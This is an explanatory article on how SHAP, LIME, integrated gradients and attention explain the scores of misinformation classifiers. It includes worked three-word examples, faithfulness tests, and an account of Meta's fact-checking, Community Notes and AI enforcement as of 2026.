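# Feature attributions for misinformation classifiers: what they tell users about why content is flagged

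## What a misinformation flag is and who needs it explained

A misinformation classifier is a computer model that scores how closely a post or article resembles examples that people have labelled false or unreliable. Platforms use these scores to choose which posts to send to fact-checkers, and sometimes to show a post to fewer people before anyone has looked at it. Many classifiers are neural networks, whose inner workings nobody can read directly, so researchers have developed post-hoc explanation methods, which explain a single score from a trained classifier without changing it. One of the best-known methods, SHAP, gives each feature (an input such as a word, a link or the number of shares) a number, called a feature attribution, for how much it raised or lowered the score. The attribution explains only the score, which can be high for a true post that resembles false ones.

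### From a post to an action

Suppose a Facebook Page with a history of dubious health stories posts, "Doctors stunned: lemon water reverses diabetes. Share before they delete this!" Within an hour, four hundred people have shared it and a few have commented that it is nonsense. The classifier converts the words, the Page's record, the speed of sharing and the sceptical comments into features, and combines them into one score, say 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The platform has set a threshold of 0.80, so the system flags the post, although nobody has yet checked whether the claim is true.

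Users can read a score of 0.87 as an 87 percent chance that a post carries the label "false" only if the developers have checked that about 87 in 100 posts scoring around 0.87 carry that label. Because the label may be crude, this is not necessarily the chance that the post is false.

People choose the threshold, and lowering it catches more false posts but also flags more true ones. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, raised the confidence it required to enforce its content rules in general. According to R Street Institute's *Meta's bet on decentralized moderation could be working*, the company halved its mistaken removals in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025, and said a main reason was that it now required more confidence before removing anything. It had also switched off some faulty automated systems, so the higher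 threshold was not the only cause. The figure covers only wrongful removals, which almost always fall when a company removes less, and excludes harmful posts that the company leaves up.

What happens after a post is flagged depends on the platform and the country. Outside the United States, Meta sends posts that it predicts to be misinformation to independent fact-checkers and may show them lower in people's feeds in the meantime, according to Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation*. The fact-checkers may then do checks that the classifier has not done, such as calling sources, consulting public data or authenticating an image, according to Meta's *How fact-checking works*. They rate the post False, Altered, Partly False, Missing Context, Satire or True. Meta adds a notice to posts rated False or Altered and sharply reduces their reach. Posts rated Partly False get a notice and a smaller reduction,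 and those rated Missing Context usually get only a notice.

Removal is rarer. Meta deletes misinformation that is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interference with political processes, according to its September 2026 policy page *Community Notes*. Meta's *Our approach to misinformation* lists debunked claims about vaccines among its examples.

The temporary demotion is the only penalty on this route that the lemon-water Page can receive from a prediction alone. Meta says it notifies people who shared a post that fact-checkers later rated, but it mentions no notification for a demotion based only on a prediction.

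### What the classifier reads

Some classifiers read only text, while others also use information about the publisher or data about users and sharing. The model in Meta's *Helping Fact-Checkers Identify False Claims Faster* (2019) used information about whether the Page sharing a post had spread misinformation before, as well as comments expressing disbelief. Meta was already using such comments by 2018, when its *Hard Questions* listed them alongside readers' reports that a story was false. Researchers have since given classifiers the whole pattern of how a story spreads from account to account. *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski, 2026) includes this approach in its review of the field.

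Unlike these inputs, retrieved evidence comes from outside the post, its author and its audience. A system that uses it searches for material that supports or contradicts the claim, then compares the claim with what it finds. In 2019 Meta had people do part of this search. If a post said a celebrity had died, community reviewers looked for other reports of the death, and might instead find that the celebrity was performing later that day. Fact-checkers saw the reviewers' findings when they rated the post.

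The choice of inputs also limits what an attribution can show. If a classifier's only input is text, the attribution can only highlight words in that text, even when other evidence would have been decisive.

### What the labels record

A classifier learns from labels, and "false" in a training set can mean several things. The most careful label applies to a single claim that a fact-checker has investigated, and it may not hold for similar claims. Meta adds a fact-checker's notice to identical or almost identical copies of the rated post, but generally not to posts that make a similar claim in other words, because a small change in phrasing can change whether the claim is true. A misinformation classifier is built to apply verdicts from old examples to new posts that resemble them, which is roughly what Meta declines to do.

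Other labels cover a whole article, even when it has thirty true sentences and only one false one. By 2018, Meta could use machine learning in the United States based on articles that fact-checkers had reviewed.

The coarsest labels give every article its publisher's rating. Siwek and colleagues trained their classifiers on ISOT, a public dataset labelled this way. Its 21,417 "real" articles all come from the news agency Reuters, and its 23,481 "fake" ones come from websites that Wikipedia and the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had listed as unreliable. An accurate story on one of those sites is therefore labelled fake. A classifier can do very well on such data by learning to recognise Reuters' house style, a fault that attributions can help to expose.

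### How Meta flags content in late 2026

Meta said in 2025 that it would stop demoting fact-checked posts in the United States, apart from certain hoaxes, and stop giving US accounts strikes for sharing them, according to its *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*. It replaced fact-checking there with Community Notes, which lets users write short notes of context under other people's posts. Under Meta's rules, each note must link to a source and appears only if contributors who have disagreed in past ratings agree that it is helpful. A note does not reduce the post's reach. Contributors choose which posts to annotate, partly from those other users have nominated, so a note does not depend on a classifier's score.

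On September 9, 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in sixteen Spanish-speaking Latin American countries. Fact-checkers there continue working until the company is confident that the notes work well. The Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, objected the next day. It argued that notes cannot replace fact-checking because they often rely on it, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

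The numbers so far give the Board some support. According to Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, Meta's 1.4 million US contributors have produced about 50,000 notes, or 0.036 each. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, offers more telling evidence: only 3.0 percent of the Instagram posts fact-checked by the US bureau of the news agency AFP since April 2025 had a note. The rate on X, which runs an older programme of the same name, was 20.5 percent. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as it did under US fact-checking. Meta's claim and the low overlap can both be true if contributors annotate different posts from those fact-checkers would have picked.

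A second change, which has caused the most trouble inside the company, is in how Meta enforces its other rules. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems wherever they consistently outperformed its current methods, and would rely less on outside vendors. It reported that in early tests the systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its reviewers did, with an error rate more than 60 percent lower. Before deploying a system, Meta compares its decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, according to *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), and people still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

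By June, AI was already doing half of Meta's content review, according to an Axios story cited by Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises Financial Times reporting, describes a narrower plan, in which large language models take over 90 percent of human review requests for some types of content by the end of the year. The models learn from human reviewers' past decisions, so their labels are rulings under Meta's policies rather than fact-checks of claims or ratings of publishers.

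In November employees told the Guardian that the result was a mess. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports their complaints that the systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that break no rule. Users find it harder to get such errors corrected, and some of the remaining teams have half or two-thirds of their former staff. Meta rejected the criticism, saying that its latest tests show the systems making 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average and finding 10 percent more actual violations, and that users can appeal.

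Those percentages are relative, and Meta's statement does not include a human error rate to compare them with. If reviewers got 10 decisions in 100 wrong, 13 percent fewer errors would mean 8.7 wrong decisions. An average can also improve while results for satire or smaller languages get worse, so the figures do not fully address the concerns of Meta's staff. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board had anticipated this problem soon after the March announcement. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better explanations to users, but warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They asked Meta to publish test results across cultures and conflict zones.

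Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement as a whole at around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Precision usually means the share of actions that were correct, so roughly one action in eleven on Facebook was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, states that the company had wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of content. The two figures are compatible because precision divides the mistakes by Meta's own actions, whereas the 0.1 percent divides them by everything people post. People post hundreds of billions of pieces a quarter, and 0.1 percent of a hundred billion is 100 million.

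None of this measures how well Meta tells true claims from false ones. Meta says the newer systems cover areas such as scams, impersonation, sexual solicitation and illicit drug sales. One system it describes caught a fake sporting goods shop from its real logo, unusually low prices and suspicious web address. The system detected deceit without checking any claim against outside evidence.

| Part of Meta's moderation | What it decides | Does it judge truth? |
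|---|---|---|
| Misinformation prediction, outside the US | Which posts go to fact-checkers; temporary demotion | No, it predicts from signals |
| Fact-checkers, outside the US | One of six ratings | Yes, against evidence |
| Community Notes, US | Whether a note appears under a post | Indirectly: contributors rate whether a sourced note is helpful |
| Newer AI enforcement systems | Whether content breaks rules on scams, impersonation and similar matters | Not in any area Meta has named |
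| Removal of harmful misinformation | Whether a false claim risks physical harm or political interference | Yes, though Meta has not said what part the newer AI systems play |

### Three questions and the people who ask them

An explanation of the lemon-water post's score might show that "doctors stunned", the plea to share and the Page's record raised it most. This explains why the classifier gave the score, but not whether those are good reasons to flag the post. The Page's record is a fair reason to send the post to a fact-checker but a poor reason to declare it false. The plea to share may be a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on truth. An honest warning about a product recall could include the same plea. The explanation also doesn't show whether the claim that lemon water reverses diabetes is false, which is a medical question.

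A flag can be correct even when the classifier's reason for it is poor. For example, a classifier might catch a false story only because the website tends to write its headlines in capitals. It might also flag a true story for a sensible reason, such as that the Page that posted it has published a hundred hoaxes.

Developers mostly want to know why the classifier gave a post its score and whether the reason is a good one, because they can retrain the classifier if it isn't. Reviewers (moderators, fact-checkers and paid raters) have to judge the post itself. Fact-checkers judge whether it is true, and a list of influential words can at most help them find the sentence to check. Readers who see a notice want to know whether to believe the post and seldom care about the classifier. The post's author may ask all of these questions and also needs to know how to appeal. Some laws require platforms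 to give authors reasons, and Meta now offers an AI support assistant that is meant to make it easier to see why a post was removed.

The explanations these people receive vary just as much. *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking*, a 2020 survey, describes explainable systems in its abstract as "providing reasons for their predictions". A reason for a prediction need not be a reason to believe the verdict, and the main kinds of explanation differ in whether they provide both.

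Cited evidence, such as the link in a community note or the article a fact-checker attaches to a rating, helps readers judge whether a claim is true. It may have no connection with the score that drew attention to the post. A natural-language explanation is a written justification of a verdict, by a person or a language model, and often cites evidence as well. Siwek and colleagues see research moving towards justifications written by language models, and warn that the model may invent its explanation or defend a correct verdict with faulty reasoning. A system can also show similar examples, which are the labelled posts closest to the one in question. These let a reviewer spot a recycled hoax quickly, but two posts can look alike even if one is true and the other false, a problem that Meta's rule on near-identical copies guards against.

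Feature attributions are the explanations most closely tied to the classifier. SHAP computes a feature's attribution by averaging its effect on the score over every order in which features can be added. LIME, another common method, makes many altered copies of a post, collects the classifier's score for each, and fits a simple model to those scores. Siwek and colleagues warn that different methods can explain the same score differently, and that a small change to the post can alter an explanation substantially. They add that people tend to accept explanations that confirm what they already expected.

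## Computing a SHAP explanation for one flagged post

SHAP explains a score by comparing it with the scores the same classifier gives when some of the features are missing. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted it from a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1951 for dividing what a group of players earns together. SHAP treats the features as the players and the score as their earnings. The calculation closely follows Shapley's description, in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), of a player's share as his "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

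### An example with three words

Take an invented classifier that reads only whether a post contains "miracle", "cure" and "WHO" (the World Health Organization). A post contains all three words and scores 0.80. To explain the score, a developer runs the classifier on every combination of the words:

| Words the classifier sees | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.30 |
| miracle | 0.50 |
| cure | 0.40 |
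| WHO | 0.20 |
| miracle, cure | 0.90 |
| miracle, WHO | 0.40 |
| cure, WHO | 0.30 |
| miracle, cure, WHO | 0.80 |

The score with no words, 0.30, is the baseline, which leaves a rise of 0.50 to explain. How much of it is due to "miracle" depends on which words are already there. Added to an empty post, "miracle" raises the score by 0.20. Added to a post that already contains "cure", it raises the score by 0.50, from 0.40 to 0.90. This is why SHAP averages over every order of adding the words, of which there are six here:

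| Order of adding | miracle | cure | WHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| miracle, cure, WHO | +0.20 | +0.40 | −0.10 |
| miracle, WHO, cure | +0.20 | +0.40 | −0.10 |
| cure, miracle, WHO | +0.50 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| cure, WHO, miracle | +0.50 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| WHO, miracle, cure | +0.20 | +0.40 | −0.10 |
| WHO, cure, miracle | +0.50 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Average (SHAP value) | +0.35 | +0.25 | −0.10 |

The three SHAP values add up to +0.50, exactly the rise from 0.30 to 0.80.

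"WHO" lowers the score by 0.10 whenever it is added, so its SHAP value is −0.10. "Miracle" and "cure" have a joint effect. Alone in an empty post, "miracle" adds 0.20 and "cure" adds 0.10, but together they add 0.60, which is 0.30 more than the sum of their separate effects. In each order, the extra 0.30 is credited to whichever of the two words is added later. Each word is the later one in half of the orders, so each gets an average of 0.15 from the extra. The SHAP values are therefore 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35 for "miracle" and 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 for "cure".

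The finished explanation does not show this division, which can mislead someone who wants to edit the post. Deleting "miracle" from the full post would lower the score by 0.50, from 0.80 to 0.30. A post containing only that word would score 0.20 higher than an empty one. The SHAP value of +0.35 matches neither change because it is an average over situations that include both.

### The formula and what makes it unique

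For more than a few features, it is easier to write the average over orders as a sum over groups:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the SHAP value of feature $i$, $N$ is the set of all features, and $n$ is the number of features in $N$. $S$ is any group of features that leaves out $i$, including the empty group, and $|S|$ is the number of features in it. $v(S)$ is the score when the classifier has only the features in $S$, so the square brackets hold the change in score from adding $i$ to $S$. An exclamation mark means a factorial, such as 3! = 3 × 2 × 1. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$, and the large sigma means we add up the results for every possible $S$.

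"Miracle" has four such groups. The empty group has a weight of 1/3, "cure" alone 1/6, "WHO" alone 1/6, and "cure" with "WHO" 1/3. The weighted sum is (1/3 × 0.20) + (1/6 × 0.50) + (1/6 × 0.20) + (1/3 × 0.50) = 0.35, as before.

This is the only way of dividing up the score that has all four of the following properties, as *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) sets out. Efficiency means that the attributions add up to the difference between the score and the baseline. Symmetry means that two features get equal attributions if swapping one for the other never changes the score. The null player property means that a feature gets zero if it doesn't change the score in any combination. Additivity means that if a score is the sum of two others, such as when a platform adds the output of a text model to that of a model of the Page's history, a feature's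 attribution for the total is the sum of its attributions for the two parts.

*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) identifies two mistakes in the central theorem of the 2017 paper, which matter to anyone programming SHAP from it. First, the theorem's formula uses the wrong weights, so in an example where the score rises by 2, the attributions add up to only 1. The version above is correct, and the 2017 paper also prints it elsewhere. Second, Lundberg and Lee wrongly stated that their other conditions made symmetry unnecessary. Van Batenburg's counterexample is a method that uses one fixed order instead of averaging over all of them. It meets the other conditions but gives 2 to one feature and 1 to another that is interchangeable with it. In the three-word example, always adding "miracle" first would give it +0.20 and "cure" +0.40, which reverses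 their ranking.

### What counts as a missing word

The formula takes a table of scores as input, and someone has to choose how to produce it. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) compare several methods and find that they give very different attributions, which they argue makes the uniqueness result meaningless. That is a little strong, since the formula is still the only one with the four properties for any given table, but the uniqueness result doesn't determine which table to use.

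A classifier usually cannot process a post with a missing value, so to remove a word, the user has to delete it, mask it or replace it. Deleting "reverses" from the lemon-water post's claim that "lemon water reverses diabetes" leaves "lemon water diabetes", which is shorter and ungrammatical. Masking the word puts a blank placeholder where it was, which keeps the other words in position, but the classifier may not have been trained on texts full of blanks. Siwek and colleagues, who masked words this way to test their explanations, warn that it can create unnatural texts and distort a model's behaviour. Replacing the word keeps the sentence fluent but can create a new claim, such as "lemon water causes diabetes". The attribution then measures how "reverses" compares with its substitutes.

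Replacement also requires a reference, which is a text or collection of texts that supplies the substitute values. A single reference can be arbitrary in ways that are easy to miss. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses height, weight and gender, with every missing feature set to zero. For the same man, being male gets an attribution of 0 if the data record men as 0, but −10 from an equivalent model if the data record men as 1.

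A more common choice is to average over many reference texts. For example, a linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If the features are independent, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average in the reference texts, as Lundberg and Lee show. Suppose the flagged post contains the word "cure", which has a weight of 2 and a feature value of 1 if present and 0 if not. The SHAP value is 2 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.8 if 10 percent of the reference texts contain the word, and 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2 if 90 percent do.

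The classifier, the post and the score are the same in both calculations, and only the collection of posts used for comparison differs. "Cure" is unusual among posts in general but ordinary among, say, advertisements for remedies. By the same rule, if a post does not contain "cure", the word's attribution is −0.2 against the first collection and −1.8 against the second. The absence of a word can therefore affect an explanation, and a display that only highlights words in the post will not show this.

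The right reference depends on what the user wants to know. A random sample of the platform's posts helps explain why the system flagged this post when it leaves most posts alone, but other health posts are a better reference if the user wants to know why it flagged this one and not those. Anyone who publishes an attribution should say which reference they used, since the number has no fixed meaning without it.

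The user also has to choose how to draw substitute values, which matters when features tend to occur together. The user can draw them from the reference texts regardless of what remains in the post, which gives what Chen and colleagues call marginal Shapley values. Or the user can draw only from texts that match the features still present, which gives conditional Shapley values. The conditional method avoids unrealistic combinations, but it can credit features that the classifier never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with two inputs, *x* and *y*, and a model that squares *y* and ignores *x*. For the input they explain, the output is about 22.5 above average, and the conditional method gives half of that to *x* because a high *x* always comes with a high *y* in their data.

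Chen and colleagues see a use for both conditional and marginal values. Conditional values can reveal that a model relies on a sensitive characteristic through features correlated with it, while marginal values show which inputs the model itself depends on. People who want a flag explained usually want marginal values. If a classifier reads only text, but one Page's posts share a distinctive style, an analysis that included the Page's identity could give it a large conditional value. It would then be wrong to tell the Page's owner that the system had used the Page's identity to flag the post.

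### Words or phrases, probabilities or log-odds

The user also decides what counts as one feature. If we treat "miracle cure" as a single phrase in the three-word example, it gets +0.60 and "WHO" still gets −0.10. Grouping the words shows the reader the combination that the classifier responds to, which the separate values of +0.35 and +0.25 hide, but it no longer shows that "miracle" has more effect than "cure" when each appears alone.

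In *Verifiable by construction*, Shupta, Radiuk and colleagues argue that single words give an analyst too little context. Their fake-news classifier instead uses measured properties of an article, such as its sentiment, readability and proportion of quoted text, and stores the passages or statistics behind each measurement. They compute attributions for the properties and then highlight the stored passages. This gives the analyst more context than a list of words, but the highlighting shows where a measurement came from, not how much each word in the passage mattered.

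The last choice is the scale of the score. Many classifiers add up contributions in log-odds, then convert the total into a probability. The odds are the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its opposite. A probability of 0.80 therefore means odds of 0.80/0.20, or 4 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. A probability of 0.50 has log-odds of 0.

Converting the eight scores in the example to log-odds before applying the formula gives +1.62 for "miracle", +1.20 for "cure" and −0.59 for "WHO". The signs and the ranking are unchanged, but the value for "WHO" is now 36 percent of the size of the value for "miracle" instead of 29 percent. On this scale, the effect of "WHO" also depends on the other words. A fall of 0.10 in probability lowers the log-odds by 0.81 if the score starts at 0.90, but by only 0.41 if it starts at 0.50.

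SHAP values are easier for most readers to understand in probability units, because they can read +0.35 as 35 percentage points on the scale they already see. Log-odds are closer to what many classifiers compute, and they still show changes near 0 and 1, where probabilities barely move. If an explanation shows "+1.62" without naming the scale, someone could read it as 162 percent.

### Avoiding a score for every combination

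Each feature can be present or missing, so $n$ features have $2^n$ combinations. The three-word example needs 8 scores. The lemon-water post has eleven words and needs 2,048, which is manageable. A thirty-word post needs about 1.07 billion, which would take more than twelve days for a classifier that scores a thousand texts a second. A forty-word post would take about 35 years. Practical methods therefore estimate the SHAP values from a sample of combinations, use the structure of a particular kind of classifier, or reduce the number of features.

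KernelSHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee, works with any classifier. It scores a sample of partly masked versions of the post, then fits a formula that predicts each score as a starting value plus one number for each feature present. If the fit gives each version the right weight, those numbers are the SHAP values. The weights favour versions that keep or remove very few words, because these best isolate the effect of a single word. For the lemon-water post, a version that keeps one word counts 126 times as much as a version that keeps five. The method also forces the fit to match the scores of the complete post and the fully masked one, so that the attributions add up to the difference between those two scores.

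Because KernelSHAP relies on a random sample, two runs can give slightly different answers, and words with similar attributions may swap ranks. Longer texts also need larger samples. Siwek and colleagues used SHAP software to explain articles of up to 750 words, with only 100 masked versions of each. A hundred scores cannot determine several hundred separate values unless the software makes further assumptions, for example that neighbouring words share an effect. Running the explanation again with a larger sample is a simple way to check whether the top words are stable.

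TreeSHAP is for classifiers made of decision trees, which reach a score through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the Page has had posts rated false before. Each path through a tree tests only some of the features, so many combinations of features lead to the same result and the method can count them together. An earlier shortcut for trees followed the tests in only one order. Its attributions added up to the right total, but *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) points out that they could break the rule that a feature's attribution should not fall when the feature's effect grows.

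TreeSHAP comes in two versions. According to Chen and colleagues, the interventional version is exact for a given set of reference texts. The path-dependent version approximates conditional values from the training examples recorded in the tree, so the two can disagree when features are related. Neither applies to a neural network that reads text, though a platform could use TreeSHAP for a model of account history and sharing patterns.

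Grouping words into phrases reduces the number of features. If we divide the lemon-water post into "Doctors stunned", "lemon water", "reverses diabetes" and "Share before they delete this", there are only 16 combinations to score. The result is exact for those four phrases, and for a short post it may well be more useful than an estimate for all eleven words.

### LIME, integrated gradients and attention

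LIME differs from KernelSHAP mainly in giving the most weight to altered versions that are close to the original. The user chooses how quickly the weight declines as versions become less similar, and may add a penalty that keeps the list of words short. If each removed word halves a version's weight in the three-word example, LIME without a penalty gives "miracle" +0.40, "cure" +0.30 and "WHO" −0.10. These add up to +0.60, although the score rose by only 0.50 from the baseline. The fitted formula also predicts 0.77 for the post, which scores 0.80. LIME's numbers reflect how the classifier responds to small edits of this post, and a different rate of decline would change them. Siwek and colleagues generated about 1,000 altered versions of each article for LIME and displayed up to 20 words.

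Integrated gradients is a method for neural networks and other models whose output changes smoothly with their input. A gradient is the slope of the score: how fast it changes when one input changes slightly. The method moves in a straight line from a reference input to the actual one and adds up the slopes along the way. Sundararajan and Najmi give the formula as

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

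where $x$ is the actual input, $x'$ is the reference, $f$ is the model and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual input. Like SHAP values, the results add up to the difference between the two scores. For the simplest smooth version of the three-word classifier, they are even identical: the slope for "miracle" rises steadily from 0.20 to 0.50 along the line, and its average is 0.35. In a real network the two methods usually differ. The line runs through the numerical codes that the network uses for words, and most points on it correspond to no text at all. Siwek and colleagues started from a blank article and used 32 to 50 points. On a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns of words, this took 0.16 seconds per article, against 1.25 for SHAP. On a network that reads the words in sequence it took 24 seconds, against fewer than 5.

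Attention weights can show where information moved inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, but they do not measure how each word affected the classifier's score. As a transformer processes a word, it combines information from the other words, and the attention weights set how much it takes from each. These weights are convenient to use as an explanation because the model has already calculated them. However, they are never negative, so a large one for "WHO" could accompany either a rise or a fall in the score. The weights for each word also add up to 1 whatever the score, so they cannot account for the difference between 0.30 and 0.80. A transformer has many sets of weights, in several layers, and anyone who draws a single heat map has to choose among them or average them.

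### Reading a plot for one post

A plot for a single post starts at the baseline and adds one bar for each feature, usually with the largest first, until it reaches the post's score. Bars in one direction raise the score and bars in the other lower it. The reader should first check which class the score refers to. In the plots by Siwek and colleagues, red words push an article towards "true" because their model outputs the probability that the article is real news. Someone used to red as a warning would read those plots backwards.

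*FakeSpotter* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) describes a real two-stage classifier that can serve as an example. First, GPT-4o mini, a language model from OpenAI, rates a text three times from 0 to 1 on 19 properties, such as emotional language, internal contradictions and treating a correlation as a cause. The system averages the three ratings for each property. A linear model then combines the averages into log-odds and converts the total into a risk index from 0 to 100. The system uses one linear model for texts of up to 80 words and another for longer texts. Together they classified 79 percent of 153 test texts correctly.

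Because the second stage is linear, its SHAP values can be computed exactly by multiplying each rating's weight by the rating's difference from its average. Spitale and Germani plot these values only for whole sets of texts, but their average weights for short texts are enough to sketch what a plot for one post would contain. The post below and its ratings are invented. I use the training texts as the reference and assume that their average log-odds are 0. Each rating is measured in standard deviations, which reflect how widely ratings typically vary across the texts.

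| Feature | Post's rating against the average | Weight | SHAP value (log-odds) | Running total | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | | | 0.00 | 50 |
| Treats correlation as cause | 2 above | +1.025 | +2.05 | 2.05 | 89 |
| References that support the claims | 1 below | −1.093 | +1.09 | 3.14 | 96 |
| Internal contradictions | 0.5 below | +0.835 | −0.42 | 2.72 | 94 |
| The other 16 features together | | | −0.32 | 2.40 | 92 |

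The largest bar comes from faulty causal reasoning. The second comes from having fewer references than average, which raises the score because references usually lower it. The post contradicts itself less than most, which lowers the score a little. The last column shows why a reader should not treat log-odds as percentage points. The first bar raises the index by 39. The second is more than half as long but raises it by only 7, because the index is already close to its maximum.

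An index of 92 puts the post in FakeSpotter's highest band, "very likely misinformation with high viral spread potential". Of the 48 test texts in that band, 88 percent were labeled false. A plot for a text in the other 12 percent would look just as orderly, since true and false posts can share all of these properties.

The explanation also covers only the second stage. It shows exactly how a rating for faulty causal reasoning affected the index, but not why GPT-4o mini gave that rating or which words led to it. One of the 19 features is the language model's direct assessment of whether the text is false or misleading. When that feature has the longest bar, the plot mostly attributes the score to another model's unexplained assessment.

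### Reading a plot for a whole dataset

The usual plot for many posts is the beeswarm, which has a row for each feature and a dot in every row for each post. According to SHAP's *beeswarm plot* documentation, a dot's horizontal position is the feature's SHAP value for that post, and its colour represents the feature's own value. In FakeSpotter's plots, red means a high rating and blue a low one, and dots further to the right push towards "false". Red dots on the right and blue dots on the left therefore mean that the feature raises the score when its rating is high. By default, the SHAP software shows ten features and ranks them by the average size of their SHAP values, ignoring the sign, so a feature that decides the result for a few posts but barely affects the rest can rank low.

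In Spitale and Germani's plot for short texts, the top row shows ratings for treating correlation as cause. High ratings push strongly towards "false", in some texts by more than 2.5. Because the feature's weight is about 1, a push that large requires a rating roughly two and a half standard deviations above average, so these texts are extreme. The next row shows ratings for references that support the claims. High ratings there are on the left, which means they push away from "false".

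In the plot for longer texts, the most influential feature is the use of references to challenge claims. High ratings on this feature push the prediction strongly towards "true", even though false texts in the study generally have higher ratings on it than true ones. Spitale and Germani suggest that once the model has accounted for other signs of misinformation, the feature reflects the careful criticism found in good journalism.

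That may be right, but the negative weight could also result from overlap between features. In longer texts, ratings for challenging references and ratings for manipulative or directive language have a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. When two features overlap that much, a linear model can give one a positive weight and the other a negative weight without either sign meaning much by itself. The study has only 293 longer texts, too few to tell with much confidence which explanation is right. The plot is accurate in either case, because the classifier lowers its score when the rating for challenging references is high and the other ratings stay the same. But longer texts that attack their references are less likely to be true in this dataset, so it would be a mistake to conclude the opposite from the plot.

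## Checking that an explanation describes the classifier

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the classifier did, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. If "stunned" and "reverses diabetes" head the list of words for the lemon-water post, most people will accept the list because those words would make them suspicious too. But the classifier may have relied mainly on the exclamation mark. In that case, a list headed by the exclamation mark would be faithful but implausible, and a developer would learn more from it.

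An explanation's plausibility and faithfulness can change independently. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, 2025) cites one study in which more training data usually made explanations more plausible but not more faithful, and another in which LIME's explanations of larger models were more faithful but no more plausible. Asking reviewers whether an explanation makes sense therefore tests only its plausibility. To test faithfulness, someone has to change the input and rerun the classifier, or try the explanation method on a classifier whose workings they already know.

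### Deleting and inserting words

A deletion test removes words in order of their attributions, highest first, and records the score after each removal. If the explanation has found the words that matter, the score falls quickly. An insertion test starts with an empty post and adds the words in the same order, so the score should rise quickly. For the three-word post, SHAP's order is "miracle", "cure", "WHO":

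| Step | Words left when deleting | Score | Words present when inserting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | miracle, cure, WHO | 0.80 | none | 0.30 |
| 1 | cure, WHO | 0.30 | miracle | 0.50 |
| 2 | WHO | 0.20 | miracle, cure | 0.90 |
| 3 | none | 0.30 | miracle, cure, WHO | 0.80 |

A word's SHAP value can differ from the effect of deleting the word. Deleting "miracle" lowers the score by 0.50, but its SHAP value is 0.35. SHAP values add up to the difference between the post's score and the baseline, which is 0.50 here, but deletion effects may not. They are 0.50 for "miracle", 0.40 for "cure" and −0.10 for "WHO", which total 0.80. The total is too high because 0.30 of the score depends on "miracle" and "cure" appearing together. Deleting either word removes that 0.30, so it is counted twice. A deletion test can therefore check the ranking of the words, but not the sizes of their SHAP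 values.

Researchers summarise these tests with several measures. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score after removing the top few words. Removing only the top word here gives 0.50. Sufficiency is the fall when only the top words remain, and a smaller fall is better. Keeping "miracle" alone gives 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. Another measure averages the fall over every step of the deletion test, which gives (0.50 + 0.60 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.53. To interpret this number, we compare it with the results for other orders. Deleting the three words in random order gives 0.40 on average, and reversing SHAP's order gives 0.23. SHAP's order gives the highest result of all six possible orders.

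Siwek and colleagues ran such tests on their two fake-news classifiers, one of which reads words in sequence while the other looks for short patterns. They also counted how many top words they had to remove before the classifier changed its verdict:

| Method | Average fall, sequential network | Words removed | Average fall, pattern network | Words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.47 | 9.47 | 0.53 | 4.93 |
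| LIME | 0.44 | 9.65 | 0.62 | 4.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.44 | 9.85 | 0.65 | 4.78 |

SHAP did best on the sequential network and worst on the pattern network by average fall, so a method that does well on one classifier may not do well on another. Its weak result on the pattern network may also come from its sample of masked articles, which was about a tenth the size of LIME's. The three methods had similar results on the sequential network, and without a random order for comparison, it is hard to tell whether they all did well or all did badly.

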